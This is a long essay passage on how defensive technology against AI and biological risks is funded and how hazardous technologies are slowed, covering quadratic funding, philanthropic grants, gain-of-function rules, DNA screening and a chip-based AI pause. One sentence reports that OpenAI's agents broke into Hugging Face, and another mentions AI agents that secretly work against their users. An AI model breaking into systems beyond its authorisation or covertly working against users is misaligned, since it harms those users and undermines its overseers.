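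More money doesn't always buy proportionally more protection. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can use AI both to strengthen their attacks and to defeat AI defences. The more a defender relies on AI defences, the more an attacker gains from learning to fool them, so an early advantage for defence can shrink as the defender spends more. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a defender who can pay to find or repair flaws, knowing that attackers will respond. Extra spending is worthwhile only where it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs, and no extra spending is justified if existing defences already deter the attacker. Raising every defensive budget by the same percentage would waste money in some places and provide too little in others.

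The overall level of spending may also matter. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's finding that when both sides of a cyber conflict invest more, attackers tend to benefit at low levels of investment and defenders at high ones. A defender with few resources leaves many gaps, and a slightly better attacker finds more of them, but a well-funded defender can eventually close most gaps. If that is right, raising a small defensive budget in step with attackers' capabilities could leave the defender worse off for some time. Governments would then do better to invest heavily early and adjust later.

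Governments would also need something to measure. For software, a government could repeat the AI Cyber Challenge each year with the newest models and compare how quickly they find flaws with how quickly maintainers install fixes. If the models found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them, the budget for repairs would rise automatically. In biology, it could hold surprise drills in which manufacturers design and produce a vaccine against a harmless test virus. Either measure would be harder to relabel than a research budget, though officials would have to keep changing the tests so that suppliers couldn't prepare only for known ones.

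## Can private and community funding fill the gap?

When governments don't pay for a defence, donors, investors and the people it would protect have to. Vitalik Buterin thinks this is a particular problem for d/acc because most businesses charge for something they control, whereas d/acc projects try to avoid central control. Even a valuable project may therefore have nothing to sell. He and several economists have designed ways for a community to pay for public goods without leaving a government or foundation to choose which ones to fund.

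### Quadratic funding

In quadratic funding, a sponsor supplies most of the money and ordinary donors decide where it goes. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that each project receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives only the donor's $100.

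The formula addresses free-riding. Suppose that once the project has $10,000, each of the 100 people would gain one cent from the next dollar it spends, and less from later ones. Together they would gain a dollar, so $10,000 is the right amount. Without a sponsor, nobody would pay that dollar to get one cent back. Under the formula, one more cent from any donor adds about a dollar to the project, which gains that donor one cent. Self-interested donors therefore stop giving once the project has the amount that is best for the group.

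The sponsor's bill can be enormous. If a million people each gave $1 to a network for detecting outbreaks, the formula would award it $1 trillion. Real sponsors fix the pool in advance and divide it in proportion to the top-ups the formula would have given. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost as a result. Some loss is inevitable, because a donor's extra cent no longer attracts a full dollar, and any extra money one project gets from the pool reduces what is left for the others.

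Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, has run the best-known quadratic funding rounds, usually with pools of $50,000 to $200,000. Suppose a pool holds $10,000 and two projects have each raised $100, one from 100 equal donations and the other from ten. The quadratic funding formula gives top-ups of $9,900 and $900. Together these exceed the pool, so they are scaled down proportionally to about $9,170 for the first project and $830 for the second.

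### Fake accounts and real friends

A fixed sum spread equally over *n* accounts earns an award of *n* times that sum, which gives people a reason to cheat. If the second project's backers put their $100 through 400 fake accounts, at 25 cents each, the project would take about $8,000 of the pool. Identity checks can stop fake accounts, but they don't stop real people from working together. An organiser could give 400 people 25 cents each to donate and $1 each to keep, spending $500 to gain about $8,000.

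Honest donors can also distort the result. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, prove that the formula overfunds a project when donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own. In their example, one project helps two people and another helps one person, who has many friends donating on her behalf. As the number of friends grows, her project takes the entire pool.

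Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six complained that the formula rewarded the most popular projects. One explained that donors don't have time to read every description, so they choose the names they remember. Most rounds cap the share that any one project can take. Gitcoin has also adopted a new formula that gives projects a smaller match when their donors belong to the same social groups. It used this formula in 89% of its rounds over the next year and a half, and distributed just over $4 million. The new formula did more good than the original in simulations, and the people who ran the rounds generally thought it fairer. But Miller and colleagues designed the formula they tested, and neither result shows that the money reached the most useful projects.

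A project's popularity with donors is a poor guide to how much protection it provides. Buterin accepts that donors support the applications they see and neglect the software those applications depend on, such as a component that only one person maintains. Defences against pathogens that don't exist yet are even less visible to donors.

### Paying for results afterwards

Retroactive funding pays for projects that have already proved useful. Investors can cover the costs in the meantime in return for a share of the reward. Unlike a prize funder, a retroactive funder doesn't have to describe the result in advance, but developers then have to guess what the funder will value.

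Optimism, a payment network that runs on top of Ethereum, has used this method on a large scale. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, a panel of "badge holders" gave 30 million of the network's own tokens to about 500 projects. Buterin thinks that a small expert panel makes popularity less important but gives more weight to personal ties with its members. The rounds show that a panel can distribute a lot of money for past work, but they provide little evidence of how much new work the hope of a reward produced.

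Retroactive funding has two weaknesses as a way to pay for protection. If a pandemic never comes, nobody can look back and observe whether the vaccine against it would have worked. Retroactive funding can also reward reckless projects. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $10 million of good or $20 million of harm, so that on average it does $5 million of harm. A funder that judged only by results might pay $10 million if the project turned out well, but could not collect anything if it turned out badly, so investors would value the project at $5 million. The funder could instead pay what a careful person would have expected the project to be worth at the start, but it would then need the kind of forecast that retroactive funding was meant to avoid.

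### Assurance contracts

People may also hold back because they doubt that enough others will pay. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes assurance contracts as one way to fund shared software. People pledge money, and the project goes ahead only if the pledges reach a target, as in a Kickstarter campaign. Nobody loses money on a half-funded project, but each person can still wait for others to pledge.

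In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. Suppose a neighbourhood air monitor costs $8,000 and each of 100 households would gain $100 from it. The organiser asks every household to pledge $85, and promises that if any household refuses, each one that pledged will get $5. If all the others pledge, a household gains $15 by joining and nothing by refusing, because its refusal stops the project. If somebody else refuses, a household that pledged gets $5. So pledging is the better choice whatever the others do. The organiser makes $500 if the campaign succeeds and loses at most $495 if it fails.

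The weakness is that a single household can block the monitor. If the organiser asks for only 90 pledges, at a higher price, each household can hope that 90 others will pay, and free-riding returns. The organiser also has to know roughly what the monitor is worth to people, or it will pay bonuses for a project that nobody wants.

In laboratory experiments by Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas, refund bonuses helped more projects reach their funding targets. But the participants knew how much they would gain from each project, whereas few people know what a defence against an unfamiliar danger is worth to them. Campaigns outside the laboratory have been small.

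### Deep funding

Buterin's latest design, deep funding, is based on the fact that people are bad at judging a project's value to humanity. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. In deep funding, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third, and by how much.

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to an open-source vaccine design. Jurors decide that 40% of the credit belongs to two programs that the designers used, and that one was three times as important as the other. The designers keep $60,000, and the programs' developers get $30,000 and $10,000. Those developers pass on part of their money in the same way, so some of it can reach the people who maintain the software their programs depend on.

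A large network has too many links for a jury to assess, so anyone may submit an AI model that estimates all of them, while jurors assess only a small random sample. The final awards use the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers. Buterin expects this to reduce the opportunity for corruption and give jurors time to think about each question.

Deep funding suits software, because programmers can look up which programs rely on which. It will be harder to use for a vaccine or an air filter, because nobody has listed the earlier work behind them. Models that match the jury may also reproduce its mistakes. Buterin has proposed a design but hasn't given evidence that it chooses better projects. The method also can't determine how much pandemic defence is worth, since it only divides money that somebody has already given.

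Money is the main limit on all these methods. Gitcoin distributed $4 million with its new formula, about 0.1% of the $3 billion cost of the vaccine in the earlier example.

### What will investors pay for?

Venture capital funds can provide much more, but they need a few very profitable companies to make up for many failures. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of ten companies and wants to triple its money. If eight fail, the other two have to return $75 million each. If the fund owns 15% of each when it sells its shares, both companies have to be worth $500 million. A company that sells security software to banks might reach that value, but a public early-warning system with no customers could not.

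Entrepreneur First, a British firm that invests in people before they have founded a company, started a def/acc programme in 2024 for founders who want to build defensive technology. Such a programme can help most with defences that are also useful in ordinary years. For example, a company can sell air purifiers to offices that want fewer colds, and the same machines would slow an engineered pandemic. If the only likely customer is a government, investors will wait for it to promise to buy the product.

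Investors also usually want a company to own its technology. Buterin observes that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines, are proprietary, and he thinks this makes it harder to win the public's trust. He adds that some projects backed by Balvi, his fund for pandemic research, are building successful businesses on open-source work, but he accepts that other important projects will need continuing support.

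### Philanthropic money

Philanthropists can fund work that no customer will pay for. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets much of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and recruitment into the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about a hundred times the maximum that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive that year. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

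These figures are amounts promised, and the recipients get some of the money much later. For example, the $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three years. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Coefficient Giving has also become much faster at approving grants. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. This process suits low-risk projects better than experiments with dangerous pathogens.

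Even this donor gives more to familiar problems. According to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), the donor's 2026 commitment to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends is $1 billion, more than six times its biosecurity total so far. That may well be the right choice, but it fits the pattern among governments and voters, since researchers can count the deaths that malaria nets prevent.

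Biosecurity may soon have more money than its workforce can spend well. Renaissance Philanthropy cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide working full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens, and says that funders expect to provide hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions, in the coming years. With Coefficient Giving's support, it is training 10 to 14 people to design research programmes that a philanthropist or government agency could fund. Former participants in all its courses, which cover several fields, are trying to raise a combined total of over $20 million. At that rate, it will take years to train enough people to use the expected biosecurity funding.

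### Money from AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Together with several philanthropists, they put just over $10 million into an AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, including tools to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users. An outside institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing and the Forum took over. The fund is less than 0.01% of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public.

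The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 American community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, so almost none paid for protective technology.

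Its giving has since grown quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million (*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). But these figures cover all its programmes, including more than $125 million for health data announced in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's assets. US law generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation has a different legal status.

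Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's work on resilience. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four priorities: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in these areas. It also plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but has not said how much each will get.

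AI companies also donate their own products. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to help defenders of essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits and model access, on top of the British government's £100 million.

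| Funder and purpose | Sum | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Grant commitments, some lasting several years |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Over $150 million so far in 2026 | Grant commitments |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in total | Research grants |
| OpenAI Foundation, resilience | Over $130 million by June 2026 | Grants it was still finalising |
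| OpenAI, cyberdefence | $1 billion | Subsidised products, training and support |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, UK biosecurity lab | Up to £200 million | Credits and model access |

Credits cost a company less than they appear to. For example, a company that charges $100 million for access that costs $30 million to provide can announce a $100 million gift while giving up as little as $30 million. The recipient also can't spend credits on air filters or laboratory staff. Credits can still be valuable to defenders if they come early. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted biodefence developers access to a specialised model. Early access could help them stay ahead of attackers who don't have the model.

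### Can funders with AI wealth be independent?

If a new safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the OpenAI Foundation would lose $1.67 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. A better vaccine or a tool for fixing software would cause no such loss, and might make rapid AI development easier to defend. The foundation therefore has a financial reason to prefer protections that let AI companies keep growing over research on how to slow them down. This doesn't prove that it will choose badly, and its priorities include independent institutions to test AI models, but outsiders can't easily see which proposals it turned down.

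The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. They attached oversight conditions that may prevent serious abuses, but an attorney general is unlikely to object to a foundation funding vaccines instead of research on limiting AI chips.

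Other donors have similar financial interests. Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn also paid into the AI Safety Fund, as did Schmidt's foundation. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving will give the charity any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, so that by default neither it nor Good Ventures profits from the companies it funds. This deals with part of the problem, but the policy doesn't cover shares that Coefficient Giving's future donors may own.

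Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy for all causes, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies. A serious AI accident could then cut the money for defence just when people most wanted it. The article also describes some evidence of independence. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory funded by Coefficient Giving, helped investigate OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But OpenAI asked for the investigation, so this is weaker evidence than an inquiry the company had opposed would be.

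Supporters of private funding can reply that governments have interests too, especially if they are building military AI, and that many biased funders are safer than one if their biases differ. This is persuasive in principle, but for now most of the money comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving provides 88% of the roughly $1.14 billion total made up of its own expected $1 billion for AI safety in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's first $130 million for resilience and the entire AI Safety Fund. The funders also draw on the same people. Jacob Trefethen, who works on the OpenAI Foundation's health grants, previously oversaw more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a move towards working with more donors,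 but those donors will add few independent opinions if they all rely on its staff to choose grants.

A foundation with AI shares could reduce its conflict of interest by selling some of them early and giving the cash to several outside bodies before anyone chose the projects. It would miss any later rise in the share price, but a fall would no longer threaten the funding for defences. It could also let small donors direct part of the money through quadratic funding, with identity checks and the formula that gives less weight to donations from groups of friends. Small donors would probably neglect obscure hazards, so experts would still need a separate budget. But the foundation's staff could no longer quietly pass over every project that might hurt its shares.

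## When does slowing a hazardous technology work?

Differential technological development also requires delaying hazardous technologies. Governments have tried to hold back many technologies, and Sandberg surveyed the results. He found no ban that was fully effective, but some came close.

### Which bans have held?

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, and the ban took effect in 1998. According to the Red Cross, these were the first weapons banned before being used in battle since exploding bullets in 1868. Interest in blinding lasers has stayed low, although armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or disable sensors. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg thinks this worked because very few people wanted to clone themselves.

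The US government had much less success slowing the spread of encryption. In the 1990s it restricted exports of advanced encryption because it was worried about crime and national security. But encryption is computer code, which anyone can copy and send abroad, and the growth of internet trade gave businesses everywhere a reason to want it.

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions, including when many regulators, developers and customers are involved. Nuclear weapons, for example, need large, visible infrastructure. Governments couldn't keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components, and they put political pressure on countries that tried to build a bomb.

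Sandberg's examples are a selection, so they can't show how often bans succeed. It is also hard to credit a ban with stopping something few people wanted. Human cloning might be just as rare if it were legal. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile weather modification, but nobody has yet made weather control useful to an army.

The main current hazards are easier to slow in some ways and harder in others. Advanced AI needs enormous data centres, which are easy to see, but demand for AI is very high. Few people want to engineer a deadly virus, but the equipment needed is getting cheaper and fits in an ordinary laboratory.

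### What does a leaky ban achieve?

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that any ban could stop a technology with large commercial potential. Nielsen replied that an imperfect ban is still worth having. One benefit is delay. Suppose 100 laboratories each have a 1% chance per year of developing a hazardous technique. On average, the first success comes after about a year and a half. If a ban persuades 90 of them to stop, the average wait rises to about ten and a half years, which gives defenders about nine more years to prepare, even though the technique still arrives.

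Nielsen's real-world example is nuclear power. He finds it plausible that public opposition stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology, though it didn't stop nuclear power altogether. Opponents made development so expensive that companies explored far fewer designs, so no direct ban was needed. He concludes that public sentiment can change a technology's commercial potential. He leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity.

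The calculation above assumes that laboratories that obey the ban are as likely to succeed as those that ignore it. In practice the two groups differ. Sandberg finds that bans affect open research and commerce more than they affect the technologies themselves. Researchers want funding and prestige, and they usually work in organisations that try to follow the law. Businesses avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules, whereas criminals have already decided to break the law.

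Recreational drugs are his clearest case. Decades of bans have not stopped people from making and using them. Criminals have found new ways to produce fentanyl and have invented drugs that existing laws didn't cover. Scientific research on the banned drugs, however, fell drastically. Research on psychedelics has begun to recover only as attitudes have changed.

The value of a ban depends on where the danger comes from. If the worry is that a university laboratory will create a dangerous virus and let it escape, a ban restrains the people most likely to obey it. If the worry is a terrorist group, a ban helps mainly by reducing the published knowledge the group can use. But it might also stop the researchers who would have developed a defence.

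### Withholding public money

A government can also slow research by refusing to pay for it. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. This ruled out federal funding for most work on embryonic stem cells, though a 2001 policy allowed it for research on 61 existing cell lines. Private donors and companies kept funding the work that the government wouldn't, and some states did too so that scientists wouldn't move abroad, including California, where voters approved $3 billion in 2004. The research continues in the United States and elsewhere.

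The amendment changed who paid for stem cell research more than whether it happened, because patients' hopes for treatments attracted other funders. Experiments that make a virus more dangerous have no comparable group of supporters, so withholding public money may slow them more.

### American rules on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and most of it is harmless. The controversy is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. It began in 2011, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded research on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air. H5N1 was then killing an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it. Supporters of such work want to learn how viruses might change, so that vaccine makers can prepare. Critics fear that a modified virus will escape or that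 someone will misuse the published results.

American policy has changed repeatedly since then, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) and later official documents record.

| Policy | What it covered | Who decided | Privately funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Selected experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The White House, with NIH identifying the projects | Not covered |
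| 2017 framework | Work expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | The health department, with an advisory panel | Not covered |
| 2024 policy | Enhanced pandemic pathogens, and certain research on a longer list of agents and toxins | The research institution and funding agency, plus the agency's parent department for the pandemic pathogens | Not covered |
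| May 2025 order | Suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" | The White House science office set the guidance and funding agencies applied it | Officials had to propose a strategy |
| July 2026 policy | Seven kinds of outcome, in any biological agent | The funding agency, advised by an independent board | Some institutions must report it |

The 2014 pause was narrow. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought were affected. The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but only the health department set up a review process, and it didn't publish its panel's assessments. The department was therefore judging the risks of research it wanted to fund, and outsiders couldn't check its reasoning.

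Whether these rules applied also depended heavily on definitions. NIH funded a study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and the resulting virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but some critics thought both should have. Defenders replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment hadn't made it more transmissible.

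The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which called for suspending the most dangerous federally funded work. It gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took 441. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the replacement as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

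The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, making one resist treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

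Under the 2026 policy, a lead researcher has to state in writing whether a proposal might fall within the definition. If it might, the researcher's institution assesses the risks and benefits, and a single independent board advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no problem. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. The independent board is a clear improvement on the 2017 arrangement, though the agency still makes the final decision.

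Federal restrictions on dangerous pathogen research largely don't apply to privately funded work. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. An institution that receives federal life science money must report any dangerous work it does with other funds, but the policy doesn't forbid that work. The policy only encourages institutions with no federal money to adopt similar checks, although failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for funding. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for private research and propose any laws needed to carry it out. More than a year later, the new policy left the question to a working group and acknowledged that stopping all such research would take legislation.

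Private laboratories do face some rules, since anyone who holds a pathogen on the government's select agent list must register and follow safety and security plans. But those plans mostly cover who can handle the pathogen and how securely, so a laboratory can follow them and still do an experiment that isn't worth the risk. The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a listed foreign person or institution. A federally funded scientist may therefore use AI to design a more dangerous virus, but may not use federal money to make it.

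In July 2026 NIH announced that projects it had already paused would stay paused until the new guidance and the review board were in place (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, though another passage of the policy allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for agencies' own guidance. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that 40 projects were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

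The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter oversight, but in the same article he says the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Almost any study of drug resistance could fall under one of the seven outcomes, so how strict the policy is depends on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences". A cautious university might drop a useful tuberculosis project rather than risk five years without funding.

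### A checkpoint for DNA orders

Sometimes a government can control a widely dispersed activity through a single point. A 2006 US law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to online gambling sites. Gamblers could get around it, but Sandberg credits it with preventing the growth of an online market aimed at Americans.

DNA synthesis screening uses the same idea, since most laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can vet the order and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and private organisations began trying to prevent misuse.

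A company that screens its orders while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fills 100,000 orders a year at $200 each and makes $10 profit on each. Screening costs an average of $4 an order, mostly for staff to examine suspicious matches. If the company keeps its price the same, its profit falls by 40%. If it charges $204, some customers will leave over the price and others over the questions and delays. Everybody shares the benefit, which is a lower chance of an engineered pandemic. If every company had to screen, prices would rise by about 2%, and companies that screen carefully would no longer lose business to those that don't.

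Many companies screen DNA orders voluntarily, but US rules have worked through conditions on buyers' federal funding. A 2024 federal framework restricted where federally funded researchers could get synthetic DNA. The May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework, and directed agencies to ensure that the researchers they fund buy from suppliers that follow the new version. This doesn't bind a company that sells only to private customers. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials were still asking lawmakers to make screening mandatory, in a letter described in HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026).

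The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for gene synthesis screening. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the rules would apply to every supplier with American customers and would include audits and tests that imitate an attacker. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would instead support voluntary standards. These could make screening more accurate, but a careless company could still ignore them and undercut those that follow them.

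Audits would matter more than the size of the fines. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* puts the Senate bill's maximum civil penalty for a company at $750,000. The company in the example would save $400,000 a year by not screening, so the risk of one maximum fine a year would deter it alone only if the chance of being caught was above 53%. The bill's stronger threat is that companies would have to comply to sell to anyone who receives federal funds.

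A biotechnology firm may reasonably object to screening if it regards its DNA designs as trade secrets and doesn't want an outside service to read them. The list of hazards is sensitive too. Encryption can protect both. In one method, the DNA maker converts part of an order into a number *x*, picks a random secret number *r*, and sends *x*^*r* to the screening service. The service raises this to its own secret power *k* and returns *x*^(*rk*). The DNA maker then removes *r*, which leaves *x*^*k*, and looks for a match in a list of hazards that the service has scrambled with the same *k*. The calculation uses a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work backwards to find the secrets, so the service can't read the order and the DNA maker can't read the list.

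The nonprofit SecureDNA already offers screening of this kind. Encrypted screening still requires judgement, because after a match somebody has to ask the customer what the DNA is for. Screening also isn't meant to be enough by itself. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* call it a stopgap while the government develops a more comprehensive approach to biosecurity and biosafety.

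### A pause button for AI chips

Vitalik Buterin has proposed a "soft pause" as a checkpoint for AI, which would cut the computing power available for AI by 90–99% for one or two years. He prefers liability, and would want this option only if he became convinced that the world needed something stronger. Governments would use it only at a critical moment, such as when near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked a catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a century of complacency.

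One way to build it is to register AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin also describes a more advanced design, in which a secure chip in each industrial AI machine lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures every week. Three major international bodies, at least one without military ties, would issue the signatures. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's computers and spare another's, and it would be hard to exempt armed forces. The design would leave out consumer laptops, and the need to go online every week would create resistance to including them later.

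Large AI data centres are the kind of expensive, visible infrastructure that Sandberg's condition requires. Chip production also has a narrow point of control. Nielsen notes that one company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing equipment, and he suspects that a competitor would need well over a decade to catch up.

Because the design needs all three signatures, any one body could stop the machines. This is useful if the other two miss a danger, but it makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each body has an independent 2% chance a year of wrongly withholding its signature, perhaps because of a hack or a political dispute, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9% a year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce this to about 0.1%, but two bodies would have to agree before a necessary pause could begin.

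The system would also take years to prepare, because existing machines don't have the secure chip. If every new machine had one from today and the world's total computing power doubled each year, the older machines would still provide more than 10% of the total for over three years. During that time, governments couldn't cut computing power by 90% unless they found older machines and switched them off by other means.

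Better methods would also gradually undo the pause. If researchers learned each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power, they would make up for a 90% cut in about two years. The pause might slow that research, since much of it requires large experiments. Buterin accepts that the measure is temporary and expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The measure is worth putting in place only if people use the delay to strengthen their defences. Governments would also have to agree to it, and those that believe they are ahead have the least reason to do so.

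### What does restriction cost?

If a ban delays a medicine that would save 50,000 people a year, a two-year delay leads to 100,000 deaths that the medicine would have prevented. To be worthwhile, the ban has to prevent at least as much harm, for example by lowering by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. It is hard to identify who would have been saved by the medicine or who was saved from a pandemic that never happened, so supporters and opponents of the ban can easily ignore each other's victims.

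Restrictions can also prevent people from learning how to defend themselves. The 2026 pathogen policy allows the development of vaccines and treatments, but developers often rely on earlier research into how a disease works. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Those investments would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

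In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban was contrary to the network's purpose (SEJ, *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions*, 2026). Finding a virus early could let vaccine makers start work sooner, but collecting it could infect someone.

A ban on gain-of-function research sacrifices less knowledge if there are good alternatives. Some scientists think they can learn enough from weakened viruses, or should work on vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. Supporters of gain-of-function research reply that only their experiments can prove that a natural virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Nobody can weigh these claims properly, because American laboratories report accidents under different rules and no single body collects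 the reports. Requiring laboratories to report accidents to one confidential database would cost little and would improve the next version of the policy. A ban may also push experiments into private laboratories or countries with weaker rules, where they could be more dangerous.

Finally, established companies can use safety rules against competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. The music industry succeeded in restricting consumer digital tape recorders. Sandberg observes that strong interest groups tend to drive attempts at restriction. The technologies that governments restrict are therefore likely to be the ones that threaten somebody's business, which may not be the most dangerous.

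DNA screening partly fits this pattern, even though the case for it is good. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supports the Senate bill and notes that many leading American firms already follow its standards. Those firms would gain from a law that raised their competitors' costs. The heads of the major AI companies also favour stronger screening, according to HEAL Security. It would reduce one of the dangers of their products at another industry's expense.

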